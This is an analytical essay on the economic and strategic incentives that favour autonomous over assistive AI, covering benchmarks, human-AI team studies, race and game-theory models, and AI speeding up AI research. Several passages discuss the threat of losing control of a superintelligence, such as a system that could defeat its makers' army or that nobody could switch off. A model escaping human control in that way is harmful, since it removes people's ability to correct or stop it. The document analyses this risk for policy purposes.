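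Anthropic's experience suggests why a company that already uses agents would want them to need less supervision. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working about six hours for every hour employees worked. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many turned to what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools that make the agents' work easier to see.

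Human attention had become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts when the other parts of a process speed up. If the company finds a safe way to check less, it can also sell customers agents that need less checking. Few other businesses have reached this point, but those that do will probably meet the same bottleneck.

### The Turing Trap

Autonomous AI can earn its makers more than assistive AI does, even if it is worth no more to everyone else. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that technologists, businesspeople and policy-makers all have too much incentive to automate human work and too little to augment it. The name refers to Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Machines that imitate people well can replace them, and workers who are easy to replace lose bargaining power. Wealth and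 then political influence pass to those who control the machines, and everyone else is trapped because they no longer have any way to improve their position.

Brynjolfsson thinks automation also creates less value than people expect. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines to do every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below today's, because most of the value created since has come from new goods and services. He notes that about 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

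Companies are drawn to autonomy partly because it lets them keep more of the gains. Employers will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, so some of the bulldozer's value goes to the worker in wages. When a machine replaces the worker, more of the value goes to the machine's owners and designers. An assistive product could therefore create more value in total and still earn less for the company that built it.

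Automation is also easier to plan. A manager can give one task to a machine, compare the results before and after, and leave the rest of the business alone. Labour is the largest cost at almost every company, and cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers. Brynjolfsson contrasts a bookshop that replaces its cashiers with robots, which might save a little money, with Amazon, which changed how people find and buy books. Amazon's idea was worth far more, but few managers could have thought of it or carried it out.

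Researchers face a similar temptation. A professor who asks students to automate something people already do knows that the task is possible and useful. Inventing a task that neither people nor machines have done is harder. Bengio and colleagues add that AI researchers have long taken human thinking as their model, and because people have both intelligence and the ability to pursue goals, researchers have tried to build both into machines. Policy-makers also encourage automation through tax rules that treat wages less favourably than investment in machines.

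Brynjolfsson gives good reasons to think that what is best for a company can differ from what is best for society. His claim that augmentation will remain more valuable is less secure, because it relies on people doing the new jobs that technology creates, and a sufficiently capable machine could do those too. Brynjolfsson also warns that modern technologies differ from those of the past. In 2022 he noted that machine learning could do every task in none of 950 occupations, but that was before language models worked as agents, so it would be unwise to rely on that finding now.

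### Investors, salaries and access to models

Training a frontier model costs so much that companies need outside investors, who expect large returns. Many investors prefer "scalable" businesses, which Brynjolfsson says often means businesses that can grow without hiring. Investors do not always insist on replacing workers, and have also funded Thinking Machines Lab and Humans&, two start-ups that promise AI that collaborates with people. But a company that has promised investors a share of the money now paid in wages will find it hard to settle for selling assistants.

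Good intentions may not overcome this. In a September 2026 essay in favour of slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. One could reply that a cautious company does more good at the front of the field than outside it, but a company that accepts this argument has a reason to keep building whatever the market pays for.

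Individual researchers also have a financial reason to work on autonomous AI. Karpf writes that he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that its competitors attract top engineers with eight- or nine-figure sums. A researcher who chooses to build assistive tools at a university gives up most of that income. A public programme for assistive AI would have to compete for the same people or recruit those who care less about money.

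Money also determines who controls the models. Even academic research on cooperation between people and AI often depends on commercial products. For example, *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tests how well programmers work with AI. It is built around GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, and uses tasks generated with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Academic teams can change what the user sees and how the work is divided, but they usually have no say in how a company trains its models. If the company trains its next model to work alone for longer, that choice affects everyone who builds on the model.

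### How benchmarks reward working alone

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with an agreed scoring method. A high score brings attention, and a small team can become well known by topping a public ranking. According to *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), researchers conventionally treat a problem as solved when the best system, working alone, beats people. The paper calls this the "replacement paradigm" and argues that it steers research toward systems that do without people.

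A benchmark of this kind seldom rewards much of what makes a good assistant, such as asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty, adjusting to a user's knowledge and helping the user learn. A doctor might prefer a slightly less accurate system that flags uncertain cases, because the doctor then knows which ones to examine closely. Kulveit and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which maximising an AI's own accuracy could make a person and AI less useful as a team, because people struggled to predict when a more complex model would fail.

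In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), the Stanford researcher Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose "centaur evaluations" as an alternative. A person and an AI solve a task together and receive a joint score. (Players of advanced chess call teams of a person and a computer centaurs, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse.) The organisers have to specify who takes part, what the person and the model can each see and do, any limits on time and computing, and how they will score the result.

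The proposal borrows an idea from economics, the production function, which relates what goes into a process to what comes out. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a web page about the project, the performance *Y* of a team that uses model *i* is

*Y* = *f<sub>i</sub>*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the amount of computing the model may use and *L* is the number of minutes the person may spend. Setting *L* to zero gives the score of the model alone, and setting *K* to zero gives the score of the person alone. Researchers can also work out how much the score rises with each extra minute of human time.

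Suppose Model A scores 80 on a legal research task alone and 82 with half an hour of a lawyer's help, while Model B scores 74 alone and 90 with the same help. An ordinary benchmark would rank A first, but a centaur evaluation, which scores the model and the person together, would rank B first. A company competing on the centaur score would have a reason to make its model more like B.

Evaluators need all three scores, for the person, the model and the two together, and someone has to decide how to weight them. If models were ranked by the joint score alone, one that does everything while the person clicks "approve" could still come first. Ranking them by how much the person adds would be worse, because a company could improve its position by making its model less capable on its own.

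Centaur evaluations are still rare, mainly because testing with people is slow and expensive. A company can run a fixed set of questions on a new model overnight, but a study with people needs volunteers, payment and often ethical approval. Kulveit and colleagues suggest three levels of testing to keep costs down. Developers would test every version of a model alone, use AI systems that imitate human users to try out designs for cooperation, and recruit real people only when a model is close to release. They admit that imitated users probably lack the tiredness, emotions and mental biases of real ones. They would also keep testing AI alone for uses where it will work alone for long periods, such as self-driving cars.

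The Stanford team says its centaur evaluations are still in preparation, but other groups have produced some results. Luo and colleagues gave 45 expert programmers and five language models tasks with some deliberately vague requirements and a lot of repetitive work. The models alone solved 0.67 per cent, the programmers alone 18.89 per cent and the programmers with AI 31.11 per cent. The models scored low partly because the researchers kept a type of task only if a standard model solved no more than 5 per cent of its examples and each of several leading models no more than 10 per cent. The experiment shows that researchers can measure what a person adds, but it is weak evidence of how often people are needed in ordinary programming. Newer models may well solve many of these tasks alone.

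*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether the model that does a task best also gives the best help, using seven realistic work tasks. Each model did a task itself and also wrote advice for a weaker model, which then did the task. A panel of language models compared the results, blind to their source. On five tasks, the model that did the best work did not give the best advice. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the models.

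The ability to assist seems partly separate from the ability to do the work, so better benchmarks could reveal differences that current rankings miss. However, a weaker language model is a poor substitute for a person because it may follow bad advice that a person would ignore. New benchmarks might change the behaviour of academic teams that compete for recognition, but it is uncertain how far they would change what companies build. A company that hopes to sell agents will keep testing how well its models work alone, whatever the public rankings measure.

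### Whether people and AI do better together

If a person and an AI together reliably did better work than an AI alone, assistive products might earn as much as autonomous ones. Many researchers have tested whether they do. The most influential review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

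The review expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with a *g* of −0.23. On the measures the researchers used, letting the stronger of the two work alone would on average have produced better results than combining them.

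People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI's help. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with help, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

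This is discouraging for assistive AI, because AI keeps improving and most people's skills change much more slowly. People may be better than AI at a task today and worse at it next year. The type of task also mattered. Teams showed losses when they chose among fixed options, but seemed to gain when they created something such as a text or an image. The gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the difference between the two types of task was clear.

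The experiments in that review mostly used older kinds of AI, so the same team repeated the review for systems that generate text, images and other content. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find, read and analyse the studies. The team plans to update the results as more studies appear. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

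The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not have been the cause. The new review also includes only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so many of them must have used models much weaker than those on sale in late 2026.

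Riedl and Weidmann (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone answered 55.5 per cent correctly. The stronger model, GPT-4o, scored 71 per cent alone, and the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39 per cent. After adjusting for question difficulty and each person's skill, they estimate that GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

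People improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Skill at working with AI was also partly separate from skill at working alone, and people who worked well with AI tended to be good at judging what it knew. In a second dataset, people could see the AI's advice and explanation but could not reply, and they did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. The chance to converse with the AI may explain the difference, but the two datasets also involved different tasks and AI systems.

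Other researchers have suggested that people can learn to work better with AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) attributes the disappointing average in the 2024 review to insufficient attention to how people learn. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a field experiment on new product development, AI mainly improved the quality of ideas, and human judgment remained valuable for choosing among them.

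These findings weaken the claim that people only get in the way, but they do not show that assistance is as profitable as autonomy. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and a person could add little to a model that answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly. An employer also has to pay for the person. If an hour of a lawyer's time costs $200 and adds $150 to the value of a document, the employer loses money even though the lawyer and the AI together did better work than the AI alone.

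Employers may keep people involved for reasons these experiments don't measure. Vaccaro and colleagues note that when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the useful comparison is between people working with AI and people working alone, and by that measure AI helps considerably. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every diagnosis will pay for a tool that makes its doctors better. Such rules can make assistive products profitable even where an AI alone would score higher.

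### What workers want and what users do

Workers' preferences might create demand for assistive AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. Together, the workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs, after considering whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI experts what current systems could do.

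Workers favoured automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work. Attitudes varied a great deal between fields, and in arts, design and media workers favoured automating only 17.1 per cent of tasks. Several said they wanted help with tedious administration but not with the creative work.

The survey also asked how much human involvement each task needed, on a scale from 1, where the AI does everything, to 5, where it needs continuous human involvement to function. In 47 of the 104 occupations, the most common answer was 3, an equal partnership. On nearly half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

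Someone can want a task automated and still want AI to be assistive. A nurse may gladly hand over all the paperwork but still want to make every decision about patients. The survey suggests that many workers would welcome tools that do limited tasks completely and leave the rest of the job to them. But employers usually buy the software, and an employer who could save a salary has different interests from the worker who earns it. Some workers may have been guarded in their answers for that reason. Workers' views may also have changed since the survey as agents became more capable.

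Investment and research have followed workers' wishes only loosely. Shao and colleagues matched the tasks to start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator and found that 41 per cent of the matches were with tasks that workers did not particularly want to automate. Research papers on agents matched workers' wishes somewhat better, but concentrated on computing. The three tasks with the most papers, more than 1,100 each, were all in computer research or programming. AI researchers may be automating programming because it is the job they know best and they can easily check whether code works.

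Demand can also be judged by how people use chatbots. Anthropic regularly has its Claude models classify samples of conversations as automation, where the user hands over a task ("translate this into French"), or augmentation, where the user and Claude work on it together ("let's write this report together"). According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), augmentation made up 57 per cent of use on the Claude website in January 2025. It later fell to 47 per cent, and Anthropic reported that by November 2025 it had recovered to 52 per cent, against 45 per cent for automation.

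People evidently still want a lot of help that leaves them in charge. But the share of conversations is a poor guide to the money involved, since polishing one email counts as much as handing over a day's work. The November 2025 figures also predate much of the recent growth in agents. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports a different pattern among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, where automation remained more common. Those businesses decide how much of a job to leave to people, so their choices are probably better evidence about the payoff gap than those of individuals on the website.

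## Why restraint by most groups may not be enough

Persuading most research groups to build assistive AI will not prevent superintelligence if even one other group builds it. For anyone trying to prevent superintelligence, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one group will build it.

### The arithmetic of many groups

Suppose that each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of breaking ranks, and that no group's choice affects another's. Each group holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so

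chance that at least one group breaks ranks = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 20 groups each have an independent 5 per cent chance of building superintelligent autonomous AI, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. Halving each group's chance to 2.5 per cent still leaves a total of 40 per cent. To keep the total below 5 per cent, each group's chance would have to fall to about 0.26 per cent, roughly a twentieth of the original. If these are the chances for a single year, a total of 5 per cent a year still becomes 40 per cent over ten years.

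Having fewer groups helps about as much as having more reliable ones. Ten groups with a 5 per cent chance each also give a total of 40 per cent. The number of groups that could build superintelligence is probably below 20, since few can afford to train a frontier model. Five groups with the same 5 per cent chance each would give 23 per cent. But the number of groups could grow as computing gets cheaper and methods spread.

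An average can also obscure a few groups that are much more likely than the rest to abandon restraint. If 18 groups would never do so and the other two each have an independent 50 per cent chance of doing so, the average is 5 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 75 per cent. An incentive that mainly makes cautious groups more cautious would therefore do little to lower that chance.

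In practice the groups' choices are not independent. A published discovery that made autonomous AI much cheaper would tempt all of them at the same time. If 20 groups always made the same choice, the chance that at least one abandoned restraint would be only 5 per cent, but all 20 would then do so at once. One company's new agent also gives its rivals a reason to build their own, so the first group to abandon restraint may lead several others to follow.

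### The unilateralist's curse

A group can build AI that other groups have chosen not to build without being greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone but disagree about what that is. Each can take some action alone, and does so if they think it would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, one person who overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. The more people are able to act, the more likely it is that at least one of them makes that mistake.

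In the paper's model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action, *V*, plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*, the probability that a given person wrongly approves of a harmful action is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16 per cent chance of approving. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 97 per cent with 20, even though each person is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it.

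One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Similarly, if ten AI companies honestly estimate how well they could control a superintelligence, the one with the highest estimate could be the first to build one, and it is also the most likely to have overestimated. Employing conscientious people doesn't solve this problem, although it may solve others.

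Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a majority vote or defer to existing laws. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because the decision would depend on one estimate instead of the highest of many. People who cannot communicate could each require stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead whenever their estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two people, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

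The same problem occurs in reverse when one member of a group can block something everyone else wants, such as a treaty that needs every country's signature. Requiring unanimous consent before anyone builds superintelligence would guard against a reckless optimist, but requiring unanimous consent to start regulating it would give that optimist a veto.

One objection is that progress has often depended on people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access presumably thought this was wrong. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The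 objection is strongest where others can correct a maverick's mistake, so it is much weaker for an AI that nobody could switch off.

### A race between unequal teams

Competition adds to the danger, because a group that wants to be careful may fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI.

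Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") is how much the team dislikes a rival's win. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

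Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake:

1. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*.
2. If the runner-up does this, its own AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about that much to it.
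3. If the runner-up stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*. The runner-up values that success at 1 − *e*, so staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses the highest level at which overtaking does not pay:

leader's safety level = min(1, *d*/*e*)

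If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A leader that chose 0.5 would lose, because the runner-up could win with a safety level just below 0.2 and would prefer a small chance of its own success to none. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

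Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

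More teams usually make a disaster more likely, partly because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 6, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

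More information also tends to increase the danger, since a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This is a problem for proposals to have companies inspect each other's work, because an inspection that builds trust may also reveal how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. However, when both capabilities and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

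They also suggest directing research towards approaches where teams gain little by cutting corners. This supports steering research, since the choice of technology can make a race less dangerous even if no team drops out.

The model is too simple to predict real probabilities. It has one race with one winner, whereas several AI companies now sell competing systems, and the company in second place can still make a great deal of money. It also treats safety only as a disadvantage. A contributor to an online discussion, *AI arms race*, pointed out that developers may need their systems to be safe in at least some ways for them to work in the real world. The same contributor suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

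The model also simplifies by assuming that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real teams have to estimate it, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that the winner may well be a team that underestimated it. The model's most useful result is that the leader's caution depends on how close the runner-up is and how much each dislikes losing to the other. Incentives that make second place more bearable, such as a share of the winner's profits, could therefore make the leader more cautious.

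### Prisoner's dilemma and assurance game

The race model assumes everyone is already racing. Whether a group would start racing depends partly on what it would do if it knew all the others were holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, compare several possible answers for two rivals, A and B, such as the United States and China. They begin with the situation as supporters of racing see it. In the table below, A's payoff comes first and B's second. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

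| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between two groups, A and B. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so they both end up with 2 although they could have had 3. Promises do not help, because each group would gain by breaking them, so someone has to penalise racing.

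Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the real payoffs are closer to these:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Each side still prefers to race if the other races, but does better by holding back if the other holds back. Each therefore needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back, which trust and some means of checking can provide without penalties for racing.

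Penalties and trust can also work together. If the numbers in the prisoner's dilemma were real amounts, a penalty of more than 2 for racing would make holding back the better choice whatever the other side did. A penalty of 1.5 would be too small for that, but it would cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 each side gets if both hold back. The dilemma would then become an assurance game. A modest tax or a real risk of lawsuits might therefore make an agreement possible even if it could not stop a race by itself.

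How confident each side needs to be in the other's restraint depends on the payoffs. Suppose A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*. In the assurance game above, holding back is worth 5*q* to A, and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is more than one third. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses payoffs of 10 if both sides hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, holding back is better if *q* is more than about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification between states could be good enough.

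The same confidence is harder to achieve with many groups. Suppose that one racing group is enough to spoil the result for those that hold back, and that each group is 95 per cent likely to hold back. With 20 groups, the chance that all 19 others hold back is 38 per cent, just above the one third required in the assurance game. With 30 groups, the chance falls to 23 per cent, and each group would do better to race, even though all of them would prefer that nobody did.

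### Why racing may be a mistake even for the winner

Whether superintelligence is an assurance game depends mainly on whether a country would be better off building it alone than if nobody built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would not, and they base their argument on the usual reason for racing, which is that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country, including a nuclear power.

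If that is true, a rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was complete. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because a rival that could not steal the work would have more reason to attack. If its spies could steal the work, the rival would keep up and racing would bring no advantage.

Losing control would also be especially dangerous, because the system could defeat its own makers' army. Katzke and Futerman add that such a large military advantage would probably require very fast progress, leaving little time to work out how to control the system. Even a controllable system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country, so a democracy that raced to protect itself from an authoritarian rival might still stop being democratic.

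Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion but also question how much a country would gain by winning the race. They think a country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, and that rivals could prevent this by stealing models, copying their outputs or sabotaging the project. They revise the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma accordingly. The danger of an accident or a war lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both sides race, and doubts about domination lower it from 4 to 3 for a side that races alone. The benefits of cooperation then raise the payoff from 3 to 5 when both hold back.

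Lowering only the payoff for both sides racing would not end the dilemma, because each side would still gain by racing alone. The conclusion depends on the other two changes, especially the value of cooperation. Someone who thinks a controllable superintelligence would bring lasting military dominance could reasonably keep the original payoff of 4.

### The best case for racing

Supporters of racing can accept all of these dangers. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's reconstruction, these supporters believe that AI able to do all intellectual work will soon be feasible, that it would give whoever controls it power over everyone else, and that a rival is building it or soon will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended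 developing such AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a careful government might decide to build a superintelligence. The government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so building is the smaller risk to it, even though building endangers everyone.

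An agreement would change this government's choice only if it reduced the chance of a rival project to below 10 per cent. That might be possible with one rival. But if three rivals each have an independent 5 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is about 14 per cent, and the government would still build. The way the risk grows with the number of rivals is therefore one of the better arguments for racing.

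In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions. If enmity is 1, doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent. A cautious company or country could use this as another argument for going fast now, so that it has time to be careful later. Supporters of faster development also say that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work, and that AI could cure diseases sooner.

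The argument about the lead works only if the leader stays ahead and eventually uses its lead to slow down. Rivals may speed up in response or steal the leader's models. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each model before a more capable one replaces it.

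Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country that starts racing makes its rival more likely to follow. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. In 2025 they did not think governments were in a race yet, because states had invested relatively little in the most advanced systems and skilled people still moved between countries. This argument gives a government good reason not to start a race, but it is less helpful to a company whose competitors are already trying to build the same thing.

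### When AI speeds up AI research

Leading becomes more valuable if the leader's AI helps to build the next model. Suppose two companies make progress at the same speed and one is six months ahead. If AI doubles only the leader's speed for a year, the lead grows to 18 months. If the leader refuses to use AI this way and AI doubles only the rival's speed, the rival catches up in six months and is six months ahead by the end of the year. A company that gives up autonomous research agents could therefore lose its lead as well as the money from selling them.

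The most detailed evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

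METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

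METR's best guess is that AI's contribution to research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In April, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can speed up progress once without making the next improvement easier, whereas AI that does research might speed it up repeatedly.

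Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether AI's acceleration of AI research continues to build on itself. If it does, Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower in work where answers are hard to check.

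Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, it applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought METR's findings already met the threshold. Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met it, but said it was relying on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

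Google DeepMind's experience seemed different. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

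In late November, however, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was also explaining why Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. AI could make releases quicker and models somewhat better without changing the long-term trend, so the interview and the report may both be accurate. The report is better evidence about the trend up to October because it gave measurements rather than a general impression.

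The difference between the two companies affects how much a company would lose by choosing assistive AI. If people still steer most of the useful work, as at Google DeepMind in October, a company could keep people in charge and still get much of the benefit of AI in research. If agents working largely alone cause most of the acceleration, keeping people in charge would slow a company down, and the payoff gap would widen with each new model. METR's estimate does not settle this, because it measures how much AI helps, not how much of that help would remain under closer supervision.

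Companies already treat information about the speed-up as valuable to competitors. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence it had found most informative, to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers". In the race model, that secrecy might make everyone slightly safer, but rivals, governments and the public then have to judge how fast Anthropic is moving without most of the best evidence.

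## Research grants, prizes and public purchasing

A government or foundation can fund assistive AI without needing others to agree. Its funding adds to the subsidy for assistive work. A research group weighs that subsidy against the payoff gap, which is the extra gain it expects from building autonomous AI. How much research the funding redirects depends on what the funder pays for, when it pays and who bears the loss if the work fails.

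### Paying before and after the work

| | What the funder pays for | When it pays | Who loses most if the work fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grant | Research that scientists propose | Before | Funder |
| Targeted call | Research on a topic the funder chooses | Before | Funder |
| Free compute | Time on powerful computers | Before | Donor |
| Prize | A result, or distinguished past work | After | Researchers |
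| Advance purchase commitment | An agreed amount of a product that does not exist yet | After | Developer |
| Public procurement | Products for public services | On delivery | Seller |

*Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) distinguishes open grant schemes from targeted calls. In an open scheme, the funder sets a broad aim and scientists propose their own questions and methods. In a targeted call, the funder sets aside money for one competition on a topic it has chosen. A computer scientist could use an open grant to study almost any kind of learning system, whereas a funder might use a targeted call to request software that shows radiologists which scans to recheck.

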